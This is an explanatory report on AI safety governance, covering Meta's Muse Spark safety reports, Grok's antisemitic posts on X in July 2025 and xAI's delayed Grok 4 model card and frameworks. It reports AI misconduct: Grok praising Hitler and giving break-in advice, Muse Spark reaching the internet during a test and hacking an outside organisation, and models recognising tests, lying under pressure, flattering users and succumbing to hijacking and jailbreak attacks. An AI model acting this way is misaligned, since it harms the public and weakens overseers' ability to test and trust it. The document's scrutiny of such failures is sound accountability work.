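Meta could also argue that the framework did not apply, because it covered only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, places the model 15th of the 101 that the group was following at the time of release. That rank makes Maverick a strong model but arguably leaves it outside the framework, whereas the ranking Meta advertised, as the second-best chatbot in the world, plainly puts it inside. Meta doesn't appear to have claimed an exemption, but the two rankings show how an unreliable score can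 make it unclear which safety rules apply to a model.

### What Meta changed

LeCun said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" after Llama 4's reception, lost confidence in everyone involved, and then sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. According to Windows Central, when Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead the new group.

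The group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had spent nine months rebuilding its methods from scratch. Unlike Llama 4, Muse Spark was available at launch only through Meta's own assistant, so Meta could monitor its use and correct faults after release.

On the same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a new version of the safety framework and promised detailed safety reports. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds a third danger, loss of control, which covers models that evade testing or monitoring. It also lowers the threshold for concern from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one.

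The change most relevant to a case like Llama 4 is Meta's promise to publish a "preparedness report" for every frontier release, whether or not people can download the model. Each report must give the risk level, the test results and Meta's reasons for releasing the model. Meta also promised further reports when it changes a model significantly. It set no deadline and wrote only that the reports would come "in a timely manner".

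Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the launch. Meta's post of 8 April refers to the report as if it already existed, so there may have been an earlier version. In the report, Meta rated Muse Spark as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, partly because the model was substantially better than human experts at solving laboratory problems. Meta said its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

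Meta also published unfavorable results for the model. The table shows some of them, along with one of its better results, all as percentages.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent attempts to get forbidden answers that succeeded | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| Harmful multi-step tasks that the model went along with | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
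| Attacks through hidden instructions that succeeded | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Harmful actions in staged conflicts with the model's operators | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
| Dangerous biology requests refused (higher is better) | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |

Meta pointed out that the second, third and fourth rows mostly concern models that use outside tools to act on a user's behalf, which Muse Spark could not yet do in Meta's assistant. The figures are still much more useful than the Llama 4 post's description of testing methods.

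Meta also named an outside tester, Apollo Research, which found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising tests more often than any model it had examined before. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In a follow-up, Meta found that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, and none of those three was about dangerous capabilities.

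The report is weaker on everyday harms. Meta said its assistant met the company's content safety standards but published no figures on this, only months after journalists had revealed internal rules that let its chatbots flirt with children. The release decision also stayed close to the people building the model. Under the framework, the chief AI officer, the post Meta gave to Wang, oversees the safety assessments and approves the release, while the board provides general oversight.

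On 3 June Meta published another report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, for a version of the model with deeper reasoning. On 9 July Meta (2026) published one for Muse Spark 1.1, which it again rated high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower after them.

Less than a month later, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked an outside organisation. US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg on 7 August to ask how Meta contained its models and who had authorised weaker guardrails for the test. Anthropic and OpenAI had already admitted to similar incidents (Osmonbekov, 2026). Meta's better reports had not prevented an accident during testing. Its framework calls for a prompt update to a model's report after a major incident, but it is unconfirmed whether Meta published one.

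Meta introduced its next models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October 2026. In the framework, Meta promised a preparedness report for each new frontier model, which should include these two, but it is also unconfirmed whether Meta published one with the launch.

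## Grok posted antisemitic messages on X

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on X until xAI switched the replies off. The company blamed faulty instructions, as it had for Grok's answers twice before that year. After the second time, in May, it had promised stricter controls.

X users tag Grok by writing "@grok" in a post, often to ask whether a claim is true. The chatbot replies publicly in the same thread. xAI gives this public version its own system prompt, so it can behave differently from the Grok people use in private chats.

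### The prompt changes of February and May

In February, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found in its displayed reasoning an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real and said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk had no part in the change and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out.

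One xAI employee had changed what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and nobody else there had to approve it. Users caught the change only after it had gone live. Babuschkin thought "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users read the prompt.

Removing the line did not bring back Grok's old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that Grok, which had once named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, still did not do so in tests in April. xAI may therefore have also steered Grok by other means, such as further training. When someone asked for more openness about those means, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

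On 14 May Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball pitcher's pay and another about a picture of a dog. Musk had promoted the same false claim. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that an employee had got around xAI's code review process. xAI did not name the employee. Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, noted that the wording of xAI's statement avoided saying who had made the change.

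There is good evidence that a prompt change caused the May answers. Informed Comment (2025) reported that researchers reproduced them by adding a similar instruction before ordinary questions. The cause of another answer that week is less clear. On 15 May Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered about six million Jews. DeepLearning.AI reported that xAI attributed this answer to the same unauthorised change, but The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not said whether the two were connected.

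xAI made three promises after the May incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, in case automated systems missed a problem.

### From Musk's announcement to the apology

Musk had been complaining for weeks that Grok repeated the views of "legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use in training. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that the replies included falsehoods, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

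The table lists the events that followed, in Pacific time. The times of the code update and the shut-off come from xAI's own account, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces in full.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| By 6 July | xAI's published prompt tells Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if well substantiated, and to assume that the media are biased |
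| 7 July, about 11 PM | A code update adds a block of old instructions to the prompt |
| 8 July, morning | xAI staff notice the bad replies and start to investigate |
| 8 July, 3:13 PM | xAI disables Grok's replies on X |
| 8 July, about 4 PM | Grok's account announces that xAI is removing posts and has acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" |
| 8 July, night | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt; Grok answers only with images |
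| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI launches Grok 4 |
| 12 July | xAI apologises for "horrific behavior" and publishes its explanation |

The best-known exchange began with an account that used the name Cindy Steinberg and mocked children who had died in floods in Texas. Grok attacked the account's Jewish surname. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with such posts, Grok named Hitler. In a later reply, it approvingly described measures like those of the Holocaust. It called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It also wrote violent sexual fantasies about one X user and gave advice on breaking into his home.

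The account was apparently fake and set up to provoke people. A real Cindy Steinberg, who works for a charity for people in pain, had to announce that she had not written the post, TIME reported in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

Grok posted many antisemitic replies, although screenshots tend to show the worst ones and some users were trying to provoke them. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, members of Congress from both parties wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

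xAI's removal of the posts took days. On 11 July another group of legislators complained that "countless" posts were still up, in a letter that the Office of Congressman Gottheimer released in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025).

xAI's account covers only the 16 hours from the code update to the shut-off, but some of the trouble may have started earlier. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reported that the antisemitic posts had come to light "at the weekend", before the update. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No Grok No*, collected replies in which Grok wrote that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood, and he placed them before the praise of Hitler. If these dates are right, the old instructions cannot explain the first antisemitic replies. The published line about politically incorrect claims, which was already in force, would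 be a more likely cause.

### How old instructions could produce these posts

Before Grok answers on X, software gathers the text the model will read, including the system prompt, the user's question and posts from the thread. xAI said the 7 July update changed code at this stage, "upstream" of the chatbot, and accidentally restored instructions the company had retired.

xAI's staff then looked for the lines that had done the damage. They ran what engineers call ablations, in which they remove parts of the instructions and see whether the behaviour stops. They blamed three lines. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

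Together these lines instructed Grok to imitate the people it was talking to. This would do little harm in a friendly thread, but in a hateful one Grok would match the tone and write something hateful. Its reply then became part of the thread, which gave the next reply even more hate to match. xAI said the lines led Grok to put an engaging answer ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

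The Steinberg exchange fits this explanation well because it started with an inflammatory post and a leading question, but other posts fit less well. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that Grok made some Nazi references without prompting from users. An instruction to match the tone of a thread should not produce hatred in a neutral one. However, Mowshowitz warned that users can put invisible instructions in a message to Grok, so a reply that looks unprompted in a screenshot may have been prompted.

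### Prompt or training?

Many people who work with language models doubted that a few lines of instructions could have such an effect. In *Grok 4*, Willison (2025) first suspected that the published line about politically incorrect claims was the cause. He then quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the prompt would not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Willison added that even if the prompt did trigger Grok's behavior, this pointed to "a much looser approach to model safety by xAI". Mowshowitz was also sure that the published line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

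Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause. He told Engadget, for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that relying on a line in the prompt to prevent hateful answers would be like "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He would instead teach the model to avoid them during post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text.

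These critics all wrote before 12 July, when xAI disclosed the old instructions. It is hard to see how the published line, which asked for substantiated claims, would lead to "MechaHitler". The old instructions told Grok to sound like the other people in the thread, which is much more dangerous. Bicking's comparison with other models may still hold for the old instructions, but testing that would require giving several companies' models the same instructions and threads.

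There were reasons to suspect Grok's training. Two and a half weeks earlier, Musk had asked for "divisive facts" to train it on, and Max Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* mentions speculation that xAI had used the replies. Mowshowitz raised the related possibility of emergent misalignment. Researchers have found that a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in many others, including by praising Nazis. A crude attempt to make Grok less "woke" might have had a similar effect.

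xAI denied this. Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, told legislators in August that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple". In her letter, which Jewish Insider obtained, she wrote that it had involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

The private version of Grok is the best evidence for her account. Mowshowitz wrote on 9 July that, by all reports, only the public version had gone wrong. xAI left the private version running after it froze Grok's account on X, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. If retraining alone had caused the posts, the private version should have produced them too, as long as both versions ran on the same model. xAI says they ran on the same model, but outsiders can't check this.

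The New York Times later tested how much system prompts changed Grok's answers by asking it 41 political questions under the prompts xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the results. By 11 July, changes to the prompt had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. A version for businesses, which lacked xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

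This experiment shows that a few sentences can change Grok's politics, which makes xAI's explanation more plausible. But it measured opinions on ordinary political questions and did not test whether the three lines xAI blamed were enough to make Grok praise Hitler in a hostile thread.

xAI soon let Grok make politically incorrect claims again. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a revised version of the published line that asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", and by 15 July xAI had restored an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect claims. No outbreak like that of 8 July followed, so the line was probably not enough to cause the outbreak by itself, though it may have made matters worse while the old instructions were active.

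The two explanations are compatible. xAI describes what changed on the night of 7 July, and the critics address why that change had such an extreme effect. A prompt can tell a model to match the tone of a thread, but training largely determines whether the model will refuse to match a Nazi tone.

Musk's comment supports the critics on this point. He wrote that Grok had been too "eager to please and be manipulated, essentially." That describes a weakness in the model's behaviour, whereas xAI said three days later that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Grok adopted the name MechaHitler, for example, when a user made it choose between that and another offensive name. Mowshowitz thought no other major model would have been tricked this way.

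Grok 4 had a related problem. Within a week of its launch, users who asked for its surname could get the answer "MechaHitler", because the model searched the web and found jokes about the July posts. Willison (2025) recorded that xAI responded by changing the prompt again, this time instructing Grok not to rely on outside sources about its own identity. The old instructions were already gone, but Grok still relied too heavily on what other people wrote about it.

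xAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing the results of its ablations. It could also say whether it had used the "divisive facts" in training before 8 July, and whether the public and private versions really ran on the same model. Grok's own statements are no help. It told users that "Elon's recent tweaks" had loosened its filters, and critics often quoted this, but a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of how its developer has changed it.

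### Which safeguards were missing?

xAI said it had tests in place. According to its statement, it checks each new model, connects it to the X account and then tests the whole system, including the special prompt, against the kinds of people who use X. Lim told legislators that the company carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update.

Either xAI did not run those tests on the 7 July update, or the tests missed the problem. After the shut-off, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies to test its fix. A similar test with hostile threads before the update would probably have revealed the fault.

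Four ordinary precautions could have prevented the posts or cut them short.

Software companies often release an update to a small share of users first and watch for problems. xAI does not mention such a step in its account. Testing the update on a few per cent of replies first would have greatly reduced the number of hateful posts.

The update changed code that in turn altered the prompt. Requiring approval for edits to the prompt would not have caught this, because nobody had edited the prompt directly. xAI needed an automatic check that the text sent to the model matched what staff had approved.

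An **output filter** is a second program that reads each reply and blocks hate speech before it appears. Messing said he would have used one. xAI announced only on 8 July that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, which implies that it had no effective filter until then.

xAI noticed the bad replies in the morning and disabled Grok at 3:13 PM, at least three hours later. A program that counted repeated slurs or slogans could have automatically paused the account much sooner, because Grok was using one trope more than 100 times an hour.

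xAI had addressed some of these weaknesses in its promises of May, and its record in keeping them is mixed.

| Promise in May | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts | xAI published prompts, but not the instructions it later blamed |
| Prevent changes to the prompt without review | A code update changed the prompt by accident; whether anyone reviewed the update is unknown |
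| Monitor Grok's answers around the clock | Staff noticed the problem in the morning but let the replies continue until mid-afternoon |

xAI kept the first promise in form. The published prompts were useful, since they let users see the line about politically incorrect claims straight away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, was already reporting complaints about it on the morning of 8 July, more than seven hours before the shut-off. But the lines that xAI blamed do not appear anywhere in the published history, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. He explained that xAI updated the GitHub page by hand and suggested that it should publish each prompt automatically when it goes live. An automatic copy of the complete prompt would have shown outsiders the old instructions within minutes.

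The second promise is harder to judge because xAI designed it to stop a rogue employee, and nobody has accused one of causing the July posts. The members of Congress who wrote on 21 July asked xAI which checks it had introduced since May. Whether xAI answered them is unconfirmed.

The update went live late in the evening, and the worst posts came the next day. xAI's staff may well have spotted the problem quickly, but the monitoring team apparently could not, or did not, stop the replies as soon as it saw them, which is the main purpose of monitoring a chatbot around the clock. After the July posts, xAI said it had added more monitoring tools and more checks before release, but gave few details.

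### What governments did

Turkey took the first official action, over different posts in which Grok insulted the country's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and its founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, in replies to questions in Turkish. On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked about 50 of Grok's posts, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) described this as Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool. Such insults are crimes in Turkey, with sentences of up to four years, and critics say the government uses these laws to silence opponents.

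A minister said that Turkey had not blocked Grok completely, although many news reports called the decision a ban. X removed some of the 50 posts and hid others from users in Turkey, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. The authorities never carried out a broader ban that resulted from the investigation. A court later ordered X to block Grok's whole account, but X had not done so when Bianet reported the order.

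The main European law was the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission on 9 July to open an investigation under the Act. The Commission confirmed the next day that it was in contact with X (Euronews, 2025, *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments*). *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (Swindle, 2025) reports that the Commission then called xAI's representatives to a meeting on 15 July.

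On 19 September the Commission sent X a formal request for information about Grok, including questions about the antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026* reported that by January 2026 the Commission had received X's reply and was still evaluating it. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and a lack of data for researchers, not for Grok's posts.

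The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok on 26 January 2026, after the chatbot had produced sexual images of real people. The summary in its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) does not mention the antisemitic posts, but the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform, and that question would apply to the posts as well. In December 2026, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) still treated the investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce its own law.

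In the United States, House members wrote to xAI on 11 July to complain. They asked what the company had changed before Musk's announcement, and whether the posts reflected biases in the model itself rather than weak filters. xAI replied in Lim's letter. Tom Suozzi, one of the Democrats who had led the effort, said he was "encouraged" by such a thorough answer but warned that companies racing to build new products must guard against bigoted outputs.

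The posts did not harm xAI's business with the US government. Days later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract to use a version of Grok. Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) reported that a group of House Democrats questioned the decision, asking whether Musk could change the government version's answers on his own and whether the Pentagon had audited it for the July fault. The Pentagon went ahead, and senators led by Jon Ossoff later objected to its decision to use Grok on its networks.

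## Grok 4 was released without a model card

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after it switched off Grok's replies on X because of the antisemitic posts. In an hour-long demonstration, Musk called the new model "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", and minutes later "better than Ph.D. level". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noted that he and his team never mentioned the posts.

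xAI published no safety tests with the launch. The model card it issued six weeks later included a result that its users might have wanted to know sooner: Grok 4 did much better than human experts on a test of practical virology.

### What was missing at the launch

xAI had plenty of test results to show, but they were about ability. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ as the AI Race Heats Up* reported that, according to xAI, the model beat other AI systems on a number of science and mathematics benchmarks. After such claims, xAI could hardly argue that Grok 4 was too weak for the Seoul commitments to cover.

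Willison pointed out the missing card the next day, in a post about whether developers could trust Grok enough to build on it. A week later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that xAI had not disclosed safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either. xAI did not answer when she asked whether a card existed or would be published. Google, by contrast, had told reporters in April that its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was coming.

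When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a political subject, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched for Musk's views first. A model card might have warned them about this fault. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it tried to align with the company by looking up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI fixed this by changing the system prompt. Asking the finished product a few political questions before launch would probably have exposed the fault.

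### Had xAI skipped the tests or withheld the results?

Two researchers at rival companies made the best-known complaints. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He wrote that there was no information about any safety or dangerous-capability evaluations and that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition".

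Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI also had problems with safety reports, but said they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and document their findings. "xAI does not", he added, as quoted by Al-Sibai in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*.

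Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, replied that it was "false" to say xAI had done no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he did not give any results.

Skipping safety tests is a different failure from withholding the results. A company that skips them doesn't know whether its model needs extra protection, while one that withholds the results may know and may have added the protection, though outsiders can't verify that. Outsiders also can't tell which of these a company did, or whether it got alarming results and released the model anyway.

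An anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong tested Grok 4 and concluded that it had "no meaningful safety guardrails", according to Al-Sibai. Weak guardrails show that xAI did too little to protect the model, but they don't show whether xAI tested them, because it might have measured the weakness and accepted it.

Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, also ran its own evaluations. It found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and offered through Azure, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on tests of safety and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its restrictions). Microsoft had a commercial reason to sell Grok 4, though it also owns a large stake in OpenAI.

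Both critics had an interest in making xAI look bad, but anyone could check that there was no model card. Barak said only that the testing was unclear. If Marks meant that xAI had not tested at all, he claimed more than he could have known. Hendrycks was in a better position to know, but he addressed only dangerous capabilities in his reply and did not say what the tests had found or whether xAI had finished them before 9 July.

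### The card of 20 August

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has seven pages of text and the date 20 August, 42 days after the launch. xAI marked it "last updated", so an earlier version may have existed. The table gives the main results. Where there are two figures, xAI tested both the consumer version and the one it sells to developers.

| What xAI tested | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
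| Answering requests for help with serious crimes | 0%, and at most 1% under jailbreak attacks | |
| Carrying out openly malicious tasks with software tools | 14% | |
| Following malicious instructions planted by an attacker | 2% | |
| Lying under pressure | 43% | |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 60% and 71% | 22.1% |
| Finding the mistake in a biology lab protocol | 47% and 44% | 38.4% |
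| Solving hacking exercises without guidance | 43% | |

Marks had wondered in July whether xAI's tests would "seem to necessitate additional safeguards", and they did. xAI described Grok 4's biology skills as the area of highest concern and installed filters that block detailed help with critical steps towards biological and chemical weapons. It added, fairly, that a high score on these tests shows greater ability to help with a weapon but not necessarily greater risk, since the tests ran without the safeguards. But the model card doesn't give the date the filters were installed, so it is unclear whether they were working on 9 July.

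It is also still unclear whether xAI ran the tests before the launch. The card has no test dates, and xAI wrote that it was reporting on the versions "now available to our customers". In the model cards for its next two models, *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI stated that it had evaluated the model "prior to release". The absence of that phrase from the Grok 4 card does not by itself prove that the tests came after the launch, and Hendrycks's account may well be right.

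xAI left out several other things:

- It did not test Grok 4's knowledge of radiological and nuclear weapons, on the grounds that governments keep the relevant information and materials under tight control.
- It cited "third-party testing" to show that Grok 4 was worse at complete cyberattacks than a human professional, but did not name the testers or give their results.
- It did not report how often the new biology and chemistry filters failed.
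- It did not report a test for hateful answers, six weeks after the posts about Hitler.

The first row of the table covers only English prompts, although xAI had written that it translated the harmful requests into several languages. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published that November, acknowledged that an error had left the other languages out of the earlier cards' results. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of the requests. xAI warned against comparing this with the older figures, so Grok 4's true rate is unknown.

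Many of the good results also depended on the system prompt. xAI's main protection against lying and political bias was an instruction to avoid both, and it found that putting its refusal policy in the prompt greatly reduced harmful answers. Such instructions are easy to add and worked in the tests, but the protections could disappear if someone changed the prompt by mistake, as xAI had done on X in July.

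The Seoul commitments were the only voluntary promises that applied to xAI. They set no deadline, but signatories promised transparency, and for six weeks xAI offered none beyond a social media remark by its adviser. Google had been faster to publish both the first model card and the dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### A safety framework three months late

When Grok 4 came out, xAI's safety framework was still a draft, and xAI's own deadline for updating it had passed. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish a framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. On 10 February, as the summit opened, xAI (2025) published a document marked "draft", which it expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development", and promised an updated version within three months. xAI (2025) repeated both statements in a second draft dated 20 February,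 which moved the deadline to 20 May at the latest.

The finished framework is dated 20 August, the same day as the Grok 4 card and three months after that deadline. In it, xAI (2025) focused on events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It listed the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which its filters should intervene, and said it had identified them with SecureBio, RAND, EBRC and NIST, a US government agency. For cyberattacks, it relied on the model's ordinary refusals.

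The framework's most useful feature was its two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 1 in 2.

In MASK, testers put the model in a situation where lying would be to its advantage and record its answer. They ask about the same fact separately, without the pressure, to find out what the model believes. They count a lie if the model has a consistent belief and its answer under pressure contradicts it.

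A limit of 50% is generous, as it would allow a model that lies almost half the time when pressed. Outsiders could check whether a model meets this limit, but they couldn't check most of the framework, because much of the rest describes what xAI "may" do.

### xAI exceeds its own limit

Six days later, on 26 August, xAI published the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. The model's dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%.

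xAI reported the figure openly and noted that it was higher than Grok 4's. It suggested that the cause was partly its safety training, which taught the model to answer everything except clearly criminal requests. It saw no serious concern, because the model was meant for coding and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. Yet earlier in the same card it had written that customers could use the model for general chat, and had given this as the reason for running the tests. The card does not mention the 50% limit at all.

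AI Lab Watch, a group that tracks AI companies' safety practices, noticed the discrepancy. The Information reported it the week California's governor signed SB 53, a law requiring the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly".

"Quietly" is a little harsh, since xAI printed the number in its own table. The violation is hard to dispute, because the framework had no exception for coding models. A coding assistant that lies about its work can also do real damage, though MASK does not measure that kind of lie. xAI's reasons for tolerating the result might have justified an exception written into the framework beforehand.

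### From Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.7

xAI has published cards for most of its main models since then, usually much faster than for Grok 4. The table shows how the results changed on three tests that it reported repeatedly in 2025. Lower is better in each case.

| Model | Released | Card dated | Lies under pressure (MASK) | Malicious tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | Hijacking attempts that succeeded (AgentDojo) |
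|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning version | By the date of the card | 17 November 2025 | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20 | By the date of the card | 7 April 2026 | 27%, modified test | 30% | 33% |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67%, different scoring | Not reported | Not reported |
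| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 1.90%, different scoring | Not reported | Not reported |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Grok 4.1 only just met the limit on lying. It was also more sycophantic than Grok 4, scoring 19% on a test of whether a model gives in to a user's wrong suggestion, or 23% for the version that answers without reasoning first. Grok 4 scored 7%. xAI wrote that it had reduced both problems by training the model to be honest and less sycophantic. That may be true compared with the same model before the training, but Grok 4.1 scored worse than Grok 4 on both lying and sycophancy.

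The Grok 4.1 card supplied the missing figures for the filters. The filters let through 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry questions, both within the framework's limit of 5%. Adding text designed to trick the filters raised the failure rates to 20% for biology and 12% for chemistry. The framework does not specify whether its limit applies to such attacks.

On 30 December 2025, two days before California's new law took effect, xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with it and renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The revised version adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured, and kept both numerical limits.

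xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains the most searching tests of behaviour in the series. For the first time xAI reported an alignment audit, in which a program builds detailed scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Grok 4.20 did better than its predecessors in several of them. It went along with users' delusions in 2% of cases, against 8% for Grok 4.1, and acted against its users less often. But when the system prompt encouraged misuse, it cooperated 32% of the time, up from 20%. xAI attributed this to the model having become better at following system prompts.

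According to the same card, hijacking attempts succeeded 33% of the time against Grok 4.20, up from 5% or less for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. In these attacks, someone tries to divert the model from its task, for example to leak private data. xAI did not explain the increase and concluded that Grok 4.20, with its safeguards, did not pose significantly more risk than earlier models. Outside testers examined an early version for deception and scheming, but xAI did not name them or publish their findings.

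xAI changed both its framework and its model cards in the summer of 2026. The framework that took effect on 30 June follows the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, which xAI had signed. xAI (2026) now covers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It explains in more detail than before how xAI assesses them, and it requires evaluation before public release. However, it no longer includes the two numerical limits or the names of the tests. It refers to "risk tiers" and thresholds without giving their values, so nobody outside the company can detect when xAI exceeds one, as AI Lab Watch did in 2025.

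xAI announced Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*, and dated the card six days later. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) opens with the statement that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities, "to inform where this model is most useful". The safety results come in the second half. They include some useful additions, such as how often the model refuses radiological and nuclear requests (97.9%) and how it responds to people in a mental health crisis. But there is no alignment audit, and neither of the two tests on which Grok 4.20 had done worse than Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 appears.

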